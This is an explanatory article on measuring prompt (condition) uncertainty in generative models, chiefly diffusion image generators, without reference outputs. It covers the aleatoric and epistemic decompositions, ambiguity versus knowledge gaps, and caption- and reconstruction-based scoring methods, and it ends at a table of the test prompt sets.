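# Uncertainty about prompts and other conditions in generative models, without reference samples

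## What a generative model can be unsure of

A conditional generative model is a program that has learned from examples to produce an output based on an input, called the condition. The condition can be a sentence, a category label, a sketch or another image, and when it consists of words it is also called the prompt. The output can be a picture, a video or a passage of text. Because generation involves chance, the same prompt usually gives a different output each time.

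Generative models handle some prompts well and others badly, and the output seldom shows how well a prompt was handled. If a model's training images never included a certain politician, a prompt naming that politician will still produce a sharp, plausible portrait of somebody. Estimating condition uncertainty means giving each prompt a number that is higher when the model is less likely to handle that prompt well. This is hard because, for nearly every prompt people type, there is no correct output to compare the result with.

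### From a prompt to an output

In mathematical terms the model represents a conditional distribution $p(x \mid c)$: how probable each output $x$ is, given the condition $c$. Language models make the easiest example. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, take the question "What is the capital of France?" and suppose that a model gives the answer "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The question is $c$ and each answer is a possible $x$. An ordinary language model writes from left to right in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

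$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

*EMoE* (Berry, Brando and colleagues, 2025) uses the image prompt "Two teddy bears are sitting together in the grass." Here $x$ is a picture of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each, or 786,432 numbers. There is no short list of candidate answers, and two pictures sampled for this prompt will almost never be identical.

Most current text-to-image systems are diffusion models. In training, the developers take a real image, mix random noise into it at a randomly chosen strength, and have a neural network predict the noise. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved this procedure from pixels to a compressed version of the image, which made it much cheaper; Stable Diffusion grew out of that work. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns by minimising the squared error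 between the true noise $\epsilon$ and its prediction, given the noisy compressed image $z_t$, the noise level $t$ and the condition:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

To generate an image, the program reverses this process, starting from an array of random numbers called the initial noise. The network predicts the noise in the array, and the program removes some of it. These two steps repeat, often 20 or 25 times, until a clean compressed image remains, which a decoder expands into pixels.

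The prompt enters through layers called cross-attention. A text encoder first turns the prompt into a series of vectors. For each location in the half-finished image, the denoising network then computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector for each piece of the prompt, and gives that location an average of the prompt's value vectors, weighted by how well each key matches the query. The operation is $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d})\,V$, where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the length of a key. The network repeats this at every denoising step, so the prompt influences the image from the first rough layout to the last details.

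Some sampling procedures add fresh randomness at every step. Others, such as the widely used DDIM, add none after the initial noise, so for a given model, the prompt and that noise completely determine the image. Researchers studying uncertainty can therefore fix the noise and change only the prompt or only the model.

### Unsure of an image, or unsure of a prompt

For years, methods for measuring uncertainty in image generators took a test image $x^*$ and estimated whether the model's training covered anything like it. *Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation* (Franchi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) distinguished this uncertainty about an image, called sample uncertainty, from condition uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a test prompt $c^*$ supplied without an image. Franchi and colleagues describe their study as the first to measure condition uncertainty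 for text-to-image models. They presented it in 2025 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference.

The image $x^*$ can also be one the model has just generated, in which case uncertainty about the image is easy to confuse with uncertainty about the prompt. Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, try to detect flawed images. They draw five slightly different versions of the network's weights, all roughly compatible with the training data, and run each from the same initial noise. If the resulting images disagree in content, the original image is suspect. To test this, they generated 12,000 images, discarded the 2,000 most uncertain, and checked whether the remaining set had improved. The method also works for conditional models, but its score changes with the initial noise even when the prompt stays the same. The score therefore helps in choosing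 among finished images, but gives rather little information about whether the prompt was likely to produce a good one.

### What goes missing with the reference

A researcher can damage a test image and see how well the model repairs it. A method called DDPM-OOD adds noise to the image at several strengths, has the diffusion model denoise each version, and compares the results with the original. Another, LMD, masks parts of the image and has the model fill them in. A poor repair suggests that the image is unlike the model's training data. Both methods need an original image, which a prompt alone doesn't provide, so Franchi and colleagues adapted them by generating an image from the prompt and treating that as the original. The repair is then compared with the model's own output, so a model that consistently generates the wrong person may well reconstruct that image accurately.

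The likelihood of a test output is also unavailable without reference samples, because $p(x^* \mid c)$ requires an $x^*$. One could compute the likelihood of a generated image instead, but that measures how typical the image is of this model, which is not evidence that the image is right.

The third loss is a clear measure of accuracy. Kuhn and colleagues chose question answering for their experiments partly because answers are fairly easy to check against a key. The teddy bear prompt has no key, since an image that looks nothing like a photograph fitting the caption may be just as good. Researchers can still test an uncertainty score afterward by asking people to rate the images or having a second model judge them, but the score has to be computed from only the prompt, the model and whatever the model generates along the way.

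### Why there is no confidence number to read off

An image classifier computes a probability for every label, and the largest serves as a rough measure of confidence. The measure is far from perfect. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows a network that wrongly labels a photograph "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty. Still, a low probability for the chosen label means a higher chance that the label is wrong, which is the error one wants to detect.

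A diffusion model does not normally compute such a number. Its network outputs an estimate of noise, and Berry and colleagues note that the exact log-likelihood of an image under the model is intractable. The calculation is not the deepest problem, though, because there are ways around it. For an existing image, the standard method is to solve a differential equation that tracks the image and its log-density together, which takes roughly twice the usual computation per step. Another is to settle for a lower bound. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, found a way to track an approximate likelihood during ordinary random sampling with no extra computation. In their tests, it correlated above 0.99 with the value from the differential equation.

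The deeper problem is that the probability of an image's pixels does not reliably reflect what the image means. Franchi and colleagues give the example of a zebra whose black and white stripes have swapped places. Nearly every pixel on the animal changes, so the two images are numerically far apart, but both show a zebra and satisfy the prompt. Changes in brightness or contrast also alter the pixel values without altering the meaning, though the differences are smaller.

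Likelihood can be badly misleading, because a high value mostly reflects a simple picture. Karczewski and colleagues built a sampler that seeks the images to which a diffusion model assigns the highest density. It returned blurry pictures and flat, cartoon-like drawings, although the training sets held no cartoons. Blurring test photographs of faces always raised their likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. Across 1,344 such images, likelihood and information content (measured by compressed file size) had a correlation of 97%, with the emptiest images the most likely. These face models took no text prompt, so the figure does not transfer directly to text-to-image systems, but Karczewski and colleagues saw a similar pattern in latent diffusion models, and adding a prompt seems unlikely to remove it.

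Text has a milder version of this problem. In the example about the capital of France, the three answers have an entropy, a standard measure of spread, of 0.94. But "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, and merging them lowers the entropy to 0.33, which better reflects how undecided the model is. With language models, one can at least start from token probabilities and then group answers by meaning. This still relies on the model writing from left to right. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that measures built on left-to-right likelihoods fit poorly with language models that generate by diffusion.

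Researchers therefore often recommend measuring uncertainty over what an output depicts or states. Franchi and colleagues argue for this because meaning connects the user's intention to the image. Jazbec and colleagues reached a similar position by experiment. Their score was uninformative when computed on pixels but useful when they compared images in the feature space of a pretrained image encoder. This approach requires a second model, and differences that the second model fails to capture will also be missing from the measurement.

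### Chance and ignorance

Uncertainty is usually divided into aleatoric uncertainty, which more training data would not remove, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more data could reduce. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use a coin toss as an example of the first, since more information about coins will not help predict whether the coin lands heads or tails. Their example of the second is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be just as undecided about this as about the coin, but can find the answer in a dictionary.

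Franchi and colleagues apply the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to prompts. If a user types "fis" for "fish", the image may show a fish or a fist, and they count this spread as aleatoric. If a model trained only on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs of everyday objects and animals, is asked for the Japanese prime minister Kishida Fumio, they count the uncertainty as epistemic. They call their notion of epistemic uncertainty informal, and others use the same terms more narrowly. In *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2026), the aleatoric part of a single denoising step is the random noise that the sampler adds, and the epistemic part is the variation that comes from not knowing the network's ideal parameters. Under that definition, the noise schedule sets the aleatoric part of a step, so it is the same for "fish" as for "fis". A formula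 for aleatoric uncertainty can therefore be correct without measuring any problem with the prompt. It is also debatable whether a misspelling causes irreducible uncertainty, since asking the user one question would resolve it.

### Reading the results

One of three measures that recur in this literature is AUROC, which applies when a score ought to separate two kinds of prompt. It is the probability that the score correctly ranks a random pair, one prompt of each kind, and guessing gives 50%. Berry and colleagues scored English prompts and their Finnish translations with their uncertainty measure and got an AUROC of 0.739, meaning that the Finnish prompt scored as more uncertain in about 74 of 100 random pairs.

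FPR95 is a stricter measure. It is the share of one kind of prompt that the score misclassifies when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the other kind. Franchi and colleagues used PUNC, their method of captioning the generated image and comparing the caption with the prompt, to distinguish ordinary prompts from descriptions of microscope images. For the image model PixArt-Σ, one version of the score reached an AUROC of 97.83% and an FPR95 of 10.32%. For Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), the same version had an AUROC of 83.10% but an FPR95 of 58.14%.

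The CLIP score measures how well an image fits a text. A separate pretrained model, CLIP, converts both into vectors and compares them, so no reference image is needed. In the experiment with Finnish, images from English prompts averaged 31.39 and images from Finnish prompts 16.41, both scored against the English wording. Because CLIP has biases, Berry and colleagues added two other automatic metrics. On one, trained on human preferences for image and prompt together, the images from Finnish prompts also scored much lower. On the other, which measures only visual appeal, they scored slightly higher (5.917 against 5.738). The images were attractive but showed the wrong thing, so checking only image quality would miss the failure.

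### Can anyone warn the user?

The practical question is whether a system can warn someone that a prompt will probably turn out badly, ideally before it generates the image. To study this, Poesina, Costache and colleagues (2024), in *PQPP*, took 10,200 prompts, generated two images for each with SDXL and two with the older model GLIDE, and had 147 people rate how much of the prompt each image showed. They then trained a language model to predict the ratings from the text of the prompt alone. Its predictions correlated 0.566 with the ratings for GLIDE and 0.281 with those for SDXL, where 1 would be perfect. The number of words in the prompt correlated about −0.1 with the ratings for either model.

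Some of a prompt's difficulty can therefore be predicted from its wording. But when Poesina and colleagues trained the predictor on one image model's ratings and applied it to the other, the correlation fell to 0.165 in one direction and 0.150 in the other. Difficulty seems to depend largely on how well the prompt suits the particular model. *Naïve PAINE* (2026) accordingly trains a separate predictor for each of four diffusion models, to give users feedback on how well that model can handle their prompt. Such predictors need thousands of scored images for every model they cover. An uncertainty estimate drawn from the generator itself, if it worked, would not need them.

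Poesina and colleagues mention that a system that predicts a poor result could start a conversation to refine the prompt or tell the user that it cannot provide a satisfactory image. The better choice depends on why the prompt is difficult. Asking a question helps the person who typed "fis", but not the person who wants a portrait of someone who was not in the model's training data.

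## Ambiguous prompts, open prompts and missing knowledge

A prompt can also lead to very different outputs that are all acceptable. For example, a model asked for a desert animal might generate a camel, then a scorpion, then a fox.

*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of uncertainty in language models, and the distinction carries over to images. A prompt is ambiguous if it leaves open what the user wants and a clarification would settle it, as with the misspelled "fis". Output variability means that the prompt is clear but many different outputs satisfy it, as in the case above. A knowledge gap means that the prompt is clear but the model has not learned what it refers to, as with the unfamiliar politician.

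| Source | Example | Would more training help? | Would asking the user help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "fis" | Only with guessing what people usually mean | Yes |
| Output variability | "Name a desert animal" | No | There is nothing to settle |
| Knowledge gap | A portrait of a politician absent from the training data | Yes, with the right data | No |

Goloburda and colleagues chose these sources partly because each calls for a different response. The system should ask a question if the prompt is ambiguous, and decline or look for the information elsewhere if it has a knowledge gap. If the uncertainty comes from output variability, it can answer directly, since any valid animal is acceptable.

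Ambiguous prompts, open prompts and missing knowledge can all lower the probability a language model gives its top answer. Earlier work found that, as a question gains more valid answers, this probability falls while the total probability of the valid answers stays about the same. A low top probability may therefore mean that the model has learned many good answers or none.

The line between ambiguity and output variability depends on the user. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) treats "Write a paragraph about an economist" as ambiguous because the system could ask which economist, but a teacher who would accept any sample paragraph would find that question a nuisance. This problem is common with image prompts because a short caption leaves most of the picture open. "Two teddy bears are sitting together in the grass" does not specify the colour of the bears or the time of day,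 and few people want to answer a question about each. A score computed without input from the user can at best reflect what users typically care about.

### Reducible by what?

The knowledge gap fits the usual idea of epistemic uncertainty fairly well. Ambiguity fits neither the epistemic nor the aleatoric label, and the literature is split on it. Franchi and colleagues call it aleatoric, as do Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*. Their example is "Who is the president of this country?", where no amount of knowledge about politics would reveal which country the user has in mind. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* calls the uncertainty in the economist example epistemic, because an answer from the user would reduce it.

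Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, stress that uncertainty from an ambiguous prompt arises when the user leaves something out, so a larger knowledge base will not remove it. Their example is the release date of the first Harry Potter film, which depends on the country. They cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, are ambiguous in this way.

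Output variability also doesn't fit the label "aleatoric" well. Like aleatoric uncertainty, it can't be removed by more training, but it isn't noise that makes a prediction worse. When asked for a desert animal, a model that always drew a camel would vary less than one that drew a range of desert animals, but it wouldn't be a better model.

Even a knowledge gap does not always shrink with more training data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two types of question. Every type B question has the same answer, a hidden bit that is either 0 or 1. The training examples are all of type A, and their answers are coin flips unrelated to the hidden bit. The model stays exactly one bit uncertain about type B no matter how many of these examples it sees, though a single type B example would remove that uncertainty.

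Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would reduce and a part that only data from a different source would reduce. For example, if ImageNet contains no pictures of the politician Kishida Fumio, another million photographs collected in the same way may not help, but a few portraits of him would. Young also considers a mixture in which type B makes up a small share $\eta$ of the training data. The uncertainty then shrinks, but hardly at all until the number of examples approaches $1/\eta$, which is about a million images for something that appears in one image in a million.

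### Variance within and between models

Researchers have tried to separate the sources of uncertainty with formulas. The three most relevant formulas compare the total spread of the outputs with the spread that would remain if one unknown were fixed. They differ in which unknown they fix and how they measure spread.

The oldest of them uses variance and fixes the model's parameters, written $\theta$. Limited training data usually leaves many settings of $\theta$ plausible, and each setting is in effect a separate model. Let $\mu_\theta$ be the average output of one such model for the condition $c$, and $\mu$ the average over all of them. The deviation of an output from the overall average then has two parts:

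$$x - \mu = (x - \mu_\theta) + (\mu_\theta - \mu)$$

Squaring this and averaging gives the two squared parts plus a cross term. For any one model, $x - \mu_\theta$ averages to zero, so the cross term vanishes and leaves decomposition (a):

$$\mathrm{Var}(x \mid c) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\mathrm{Var}(x \mid c, \theta)\right] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta\left(\mathbb{E}[x \mid c, \theta]\right)$$

Suppose $x$ is just the brightness of an image and two models are equally plausible. One produces 0 or 2 at even odds, and the other produces 4 or 6 at even odds. Each model's outputs have a variance of 1, and the two means, 1 and 5, have a variance of 4. The pooled outputs 0, 2, 4 and 6 have a variance of 5, which is 1 + 4.

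Berry and colleagues call the first term aleatoric and the second epistemic, and their method estimates only the second. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* splits uncertainty in this form at a single denoising step and proposes accumulating the results along the chain of steps.

Variance is convenient because it needs only numbers and averages, but averages can hide differences between models. If one model draws black cats and white cats equally often, and another draws only grey cats, their mean brightness may be the same. The second term is then zero even though the models' outputs differ. The zebra with swapped stripes has the reverse problem, a large numerical difference with no difference in meaning.

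### Entropy, with the model held fixed

Entropy measures uncertainty without averaging pictures. It is calculated from the probabilities of the possible outputs, such as the different things that the images for one prompt might show. Measured in bits, it is $H = -\sum p \log_2 p$, which is 0 if the outcome is certain and 1 for a fair coin.

The second formula also needs mutual information, written $I(x;\theta \mid c)$. This is the average of $\log_2 \frac{p(x \mid c, \theta)}{p(x \mid c)}$, or how much more probable an output becomes, on a log scale, once one knows which model produced it. Writing the logarithm of the ratio as a difference of two logarithms turns it into a difference of two entropies, and rearranging gives decomposition (b):

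$$H(x \mid c) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[H(x \mid c, \theta)\right] + I(x; \theta \mid c)$$

The first term is the average entropy within a model, usually called aleatoric uncertainty. The second, usually called epistemic uncertainty, is large if the plausible models give different distributions of outputs. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, explain that the first is called aleatoric because this variability would persist even if one knew the parameters exactly.

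That explanation holds only if each plausible model gives the right distribution of outputs for the prompt, so that the entropy within each model reflects real variety. A model trained without images of the politician may instead generate portraits of many different middle-aged men. If every plausible model does so with the same distribution, knowing which model generated a portrait gives no information about the portrait. The mutual information is then zero, and all the uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge is included in the term labelled aleatoric.

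Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that, with limited training data, the first term only estimates the entropy that would remain after unlimited data, and the estimate can be badly off. Labeling the mutual-information term epistemic is also a problem. In Young's example, the mutual information is one bit, but no amount of type A data reduces it. Young uses this to prove that epistemic uncertainty cannot always be both the mutual-information term and the part that vanishes with more training data.

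*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) notes that the mutual-information term has no tractable estimator for large language models, and uses variance for the epistemic part instead.

### Entropy, with the prompt made clear

Hou and colleagues leave the model alone and vary the prompt. Let $z$ be a clarification, meaning a more specific prompt that is consistent with the original, and let $p(z \mid c)$ be how likely each clarification is to be what the user meant. Suppose that the system first picks a clarification and then generates from it, so that the original prompt affects the output only through $z$. The algebra is the same as before, with $z$ in the place of $\theta$, and the result is decomposition (c):

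$$H(x \mid c) = H(x \mid z) + I(x; z \mid c)$$

Here $H(x \mid z)$ is the entropy that remains after the prompt is clarified, averaged over the clarifications. The mutual information is now high if different clarifications lead to different outputs. Hou and colleagues call it the aleatoric uncertainty due to ambiguity, and they interpret the remaining entropy as epistemic uncertainty.

The conditional entropy left over in decompositions (b) and (c) is called aleatoric in (b) and epistemic in (c). Decomposition (b) fixes $\theta$, which removes uncertainty about the model and leaves whatever comes from the prompt and the world. Decomposition (c) fixes $z$, which removes uncertainty about the prompt and leaves whatever comes from the model, but it also leaves output variability.

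The leftover in (c) is purely epistemic only if a model with complete knowledge would give one answer to each clarified prompt. Hou and colleagues explicitly assume this by requiring that ambiguity be the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. They concede that their reading departs from the traditional definition, and concentrate on the ambiguity term. The assumption is reasonable for "What is 2+3?" but fails for most image prompts. "Two brown teddy bears in long grass at noon" still allows countless images, so the leftover can be high even for a model with complete knowledge of teddy bears. Measuring entropy over what an image depicts will shrink this leftover but generally won't remove it.

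The ambiguity label is reliable only if the clarifications cover what users might mean, in roughly the right proportions, and settle only what users would want settled. For example, if the program that writes the clarifications turns "Name a desert animal" into "Name a camel" and "Name a scorpion", each one leads to a different answer. The mutual information then rises, and harmless variety in the answers looks like ambiguity.

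### One bit from two clarifications

The prompt "a photo of a bat" illustrates the difference between the terms in (c). It has two equally likely clarifications, the animal and the baseball bat. If the model always draws the object named in the clarification, the unclarified prompt yields each image half the time, so $H(x \mid c)$ is 1 bit. The clarification determines the image, so $H(x \mid z)$ is 0 and the whole bit comes from uncertainty about the clarification.

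Now suppose that with each clarification, the model generates image A or image B with equal probability. The unclarified prompt again gives each image half the time, and $H(x \mid c)$ is again 1 bit. But $H(x \mid z)$ is also 1 bit, so $I(x; z \mid c)$ is 0, and asking the user to clarify would not reduce the uncertainty about the image. Someone who sampled only from the original prompt would see the same mixture of images in both situations.

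Most real prompts will fall somewhere in between. If each clarification yields its own image 90% of the time and the other image 10%, the clarification removes about 0.53 bits of uncertainty and leaves 0.47.

The leftover bit in the second situation still has no clear cause. Two rewordings of the request for a desert animal could each give a camel or a scorpion at even odds, and both answers are right. Two rewordings of the request for the politician could each give one of two strangers, and both are wrong. The numbers are identical. To tell these apart, one could apply decomposition (b) within each clarification:

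$$H(x \mid c) = I(x; z \mid c) + I(x; \theta \mid z) + \mathbb{E}_{z,\theta}\left[H(x \mid z, \theta)\right]$$

The three terms then roughly correspond to ambiguity, knowledge gap and output variability. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) suggests this kind of experiment, changing the parameters to probe the model and the clarification to probe the prompt. It takes a lot of computation because it needs several models as well as several clarifications, and the conditions on both sets of labels still apply.

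All of these formulas can also miss a knowledge gap, because they divide up the spread in a model's outputs and a consistent mistake produces no spread. Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar (2025), in *How Confident are Video Models?*, asked a video model for Jeff Einstein walking on a beach and got a video of Albert Einstein. If a model did this every time, whatever the clarification, the entropy over who appears in the video would be zero.

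Mei and colleagues use a formula that resembles (c) but has a different second term. In the notation used here, it is $H(x \mid c) = H(x \mid z) + H(z \mid c)$. The sum on the right is the joint entropy of the output and the clarification, which exceeds $H(x \mid c)$ by $H(z \mid x, c)$, the uncertainty about the clarification that remains after seeing the output. In the first bat example this excess is zero and the formula works. In the second, the formula gives 2 bits for an output whose entropy is only 1 bit. The term $H(z \mid c)$ may still be a good measure of how vague a prompt is, and it should be higher for "a cat doing something" than for "a cat napping". But it also counts differences between clarifications that don't affect the video.

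### The dispute over the two labels

Kirchhof and colleagues think the aleatoric and epistemic labels poorly suit language models that talk with people, partly because the definitions conflict even in toy problems. Suppose a model must predict a yes-or-no outcome, and the data have ruled out every hypothesis except "always yes" and "always no". Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, but close to its minimum if it means the number of them. Aleatoric uncertainty has a similar problem. When someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, the remaining error is irreducible if the model must be a straight line, but reducible if it can be a curve.

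They also cite experiments on image classifiers in which estimates of the two uncertainties had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. This is good evidence that common estimators fail to separate the two. It is weaker evidence against the concepts, since two different things can be hard to measure separately, and results from classifiers may not hold for image generators.

The argument from conversation is more relevant to prompts. Some uncertainty seems aleatoric because the system cannot remove it using only what the user has typed so far, but it also seems epistemic because asking the user a question may remove it. Kirchhof and colleagues agree with an older view from engineering, in which modellers use the labels to mark which uncertainty they intend to reduce. They would rather directly study what information is missing from prompts and when to ask for it.

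Bickford Smith and colleagues object on different grounds. They argue that researchers want to talk about at least four things, namely a model's uncertainty, how far new data would reduce it, how well the model performs, and how varied the real data are. Two words cannot cover them. Their replacement begins with a decision. If a person must take an action $a$, and $\ell(a, x)$ is the loss when the outcome turns out to be $x$, then the uncertainty of a belief $p$ is the loss that the person expects from the best available action:

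$$h(p) = \min_a \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\ell(a, x)\right]$$

This is the variance under squared-error loss and the entropy under logarithmic loss, so the totals in (a) and (b) are answers to two different decision problems. The reducible part is the expected fall in $h$ after new data, which is defined only once someone specifies how the data will be collected and how the model will learn from them. This agrees with Young's result. Bickford Smith and colleagues also warn that a model's own uncertainty does not show whether to trust it, as the Einstein video illustrates.

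*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) agrees that the two words have too many meanings, but would include a separate bias term in the measure to compare the output with the outside world. This term could in principle detect a consistent mistake, but it would need something to compare the output with, which a prompt alone does not provide.

Defenders of the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty mostly argue that it is useful. Kang and colleagues connect epistemic uncertainty to hallucination (plausible but false content), because a model that must answer without the relevant knowledge is more likely to invent something. They class both ambiguous wording and questions with several valid answers as aleatoric uncertainty. This works if the only aim is to catch hallucinations, but it doesn't separate prompts that call for a clarifying question from those that don't. Kirchhof and colleagues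 accept that the terms convey a rough intention and are still useful for choosing training data. They ask only that authors define the terms each time.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues keep the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" but redefine them. They call uncertainty epistemic if some available experiment would reduce it, and an experiment can be a question to the user as well as a new training run. They criticize Hou and colleagues for calling ambiguity aleatoric, and hence irreducible, while proposing to reduce it by asking the user. They acknowledge that their own definition is limited because one has to think of a possible source of uncertainty before one can test for it.

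It also makes the label depend on the system. Uncertainty about what "fis" means is epistemic for a chatbot that can ask the user, but effectively aleatoric for an image generator that takes one prompt and returns one picture. Hüllermeier and Waegeman made the related point in 2019 that the source of an agent's uncertainty may not matter if the agent has to decide immediately.

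## Comparing generated images with each other and with the prompt

Separating ambiguity from missing knowledge requires several models, several clarifications or both. Franchi and colleagues looked for scores that need only one trained image generator. The simplest, 2XDM, compares two images generated from the same prompt. The others are DDPM-OOD and LMD, the adapted repair methods, and PUNC, their own captioning method.

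The general idea appeared earlier in a workshop paper, *Risk-Aware Image Generation by Estimating and Propagating Uncertainty*, which presented a version of Stable Diffusion that estimates uncertainty in order to spot failures and improve prompts. But Franchi and colleagues tested all four methods on the same prompts, and the results contradict some of the reasoning behind the methods.

### Two images from one prompt

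2XDM generates two images independently from the same prompt and treats a large difference between them as a sign of uncertainty. It assumes that the images should look alike if the model has little uncertainty about what the prompt refers to. The approach comes from work on language models, such as Kuhn and colleagues' work on semantic entropy, in which researchers ask a model the same question repeatedly and check whether the answers agree.

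The result depends on the measure of difference, and Franchi and colleagues tried two. Mean squared error (MSE) compares the images pixel by pixel. LPIPS compares the features that a neural network computes from each image, which usually agrees better with human judgments of similarity. Neither measures only differences in meaning, so two photographs of a brown dog facing opposite ways will differ on both.

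### Repairing a generated image

For the adapted version of DDPM-OOD, Franchi and colleagues take the generated image $\hat{x}_0$ and mix in random noise $\epsilon$ at several strengths $t$:

$$x_t = a_t\,\hat{x}_0 + \sigma_t\,\epsilon$$

A larger $t$ means more noise and less of the original image. The score increases with the distance between the denoised images and $\hat{x}_0$. With weak noise, most of the image remains, so the model is unlikely to denoise it badly. With very strong noise, almost none of the image remains, so the model effectively generates a second image and the method resembles 2XDM.

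LMD makes the same comparison after masking parts of the image. Both methods need a generator that works in many steps.

A poor repair of an image the model has just generated is weaker evidence of missing knowledge than a poor repair of a test image. The adapted methods measure how tightly the prompt and the surviving parts of the image constrain the rest. Franchi and colleagues expect them to constrain it less tightly when the prompt is ambiguous or the concept is unfamiliar. The subject of the image should also matter, because a model can easily fill a hole in a field of evenly spaced dots whether or not it has learned what the dots are supposed to be.

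### Putting the image into words

PUNC compares the prompt with a caption of one generated image, instead of comparing images. A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) writes the caption, and the uncertainty score is higher the less the caption resembles the prompt. This works well for the zebra with swapped stripes, since a caption of either version will include the word "zebra".

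One detail of the method is unclear. Franchi and colleagues write the caption $\hat{c}$ as

$$\hat{c} = f^{\mathrm{txt}}\left(c^*, f^{\mathrm{img}}(x)\right)$$

where $f^{\mathrm{img}}$ encodes the image, $f^{\mathrm{txt}}$ writes the text and $c^*$ is the test prompt. Read literally, the captioner receives the prompt along with the image. That would be a serious flaw, because a captioner that had just read "tissue sample" could repeat those words whatever the image showed.

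The examples in the supplement suggest that the captioner receives the image and a request to describe it, but not the prompt. For a prompt requesting a microscopic view of a tissue sample, Molmo, the main captioner, described one generator's image as colourful rocks or crystals and another's as pebbles or stones. A captioner with access to the prompt seems unlikely to have given either description. Franchi and colleagues also write that they usually ask the model to describe the image, whereas in a side experiment on politicians they asked it yes-or-no questions.

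### Recall and precision by hand

The caption also lets Franchi and colleagues look for the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Suppose one could list every concept in the prompt and every concept in the image. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{concepts in both}}{\text{concepts in the prompt}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{concepts in both}}{\text{concepts in the image}}$$

Low recall is treated as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, because a model that has not learned a concept tends to leave it out of the image. Low precision is treated as a sign of aleatoric uncertainty, because the model adds details of its own when the prompt specifies little.

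In practice they approximate concepts with words. Let $P$ be the prompt and $D$ the caption, with lengths $|P|$ and $|D|$. ROUGE-1, a measure from research on automatic summaries, counts the words that the two texts share:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\sum_w \min\left(n_w(P), n_w(D)\right)}{|P|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\sum_w \min\left(n_w(P), n_w(D)\right)}{|D|}$$

Here $n_w(P)$ is the number of times the word $w$ occurs in the prompt. ROUGE-L replaces the numerator with the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed.

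BERTScore compares meanings more loosely. A text encoder turns each token into a vector, and each token is paired with the most similar token in the other text, as measured by the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \max_{d \in D} \cos(p, d), \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} \max_{p \in P} \cos(d, p)$$

For example, the prompt "a camel beside a red tent" has six words, and the caption "a red tent beside a horse at night" has eight. They share "a" twice, "red", "tent" and "beside", so ROUGE-1 recall is 5/6, or 0.83, and precision is 5/8, or 0.63. The longest common subsequence has three words ("a red tent"), which gives a ROUGE-L recall of 0.50 and a precision of 0.38. The ROUGE-L scores are lower because the caption mentions the tent first, although the order makes no difference to the scene.

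For BERTScore, suppose identical words have a similarity of 1, "camel" and "horse" have a similarity of 0.7, and "at" and "night" each have a similarity of 0.4 with their best match. With these invented values, recall is 5.7/6, or 0.95, and precision is 6.5/8, or 0.81. Real similarities also depend on context.

If we count concepts, the prompt contains a camel and a red tent, and the image contains a horse, a red tent and night. Recall is 1/2 because the model drew the tent but not the camel, and precision is 1/3 because only one of the three concepts in the image was in the prompt. BERTScore recall is still close to perfect, because a horse is rather like a camel and the other words match.

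The example also shows why recall and precision do not cleanly separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Models usually draw something else in place of an unfamiliar object, so the missing camel lowers recall and the horse lowers precision. The night also lowers precision, as intended, because the prompt doesn't mention the time of day. But that is output variability, and a user who doesn't care about the time of day would have nothing to clarify.

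### The test prompts

To test the four methods, Franchi and colleagues assembled a set of ordinary prompts and several sets that ought to cause trouble.

| Prompt set | Number | Source | Intended problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20,000 | Detailed GPT-4 descriptions of ImageNet photographs | None |
| Remote sensing | 20,000 | Captions of satellite and aerial images | Unfamiliar subject |
| Microscopy | 10,000 | Captions of microscope images | Unfamiliar subject |
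| Texture | 5,000 | Captions of close-up surfaces | Unfamiliar subject |
| Vague | 2,000 | "An image of" plus the name of an ImageNet category | Too little detail |
| Adversarial | 1,000 | Normal prompts altered by an automated attack on diffusion models | Misleading wording |
| Corrupted | 20,000 | Normal prompts with language mistakes; a second level also drops half the words | Errors and gaps |

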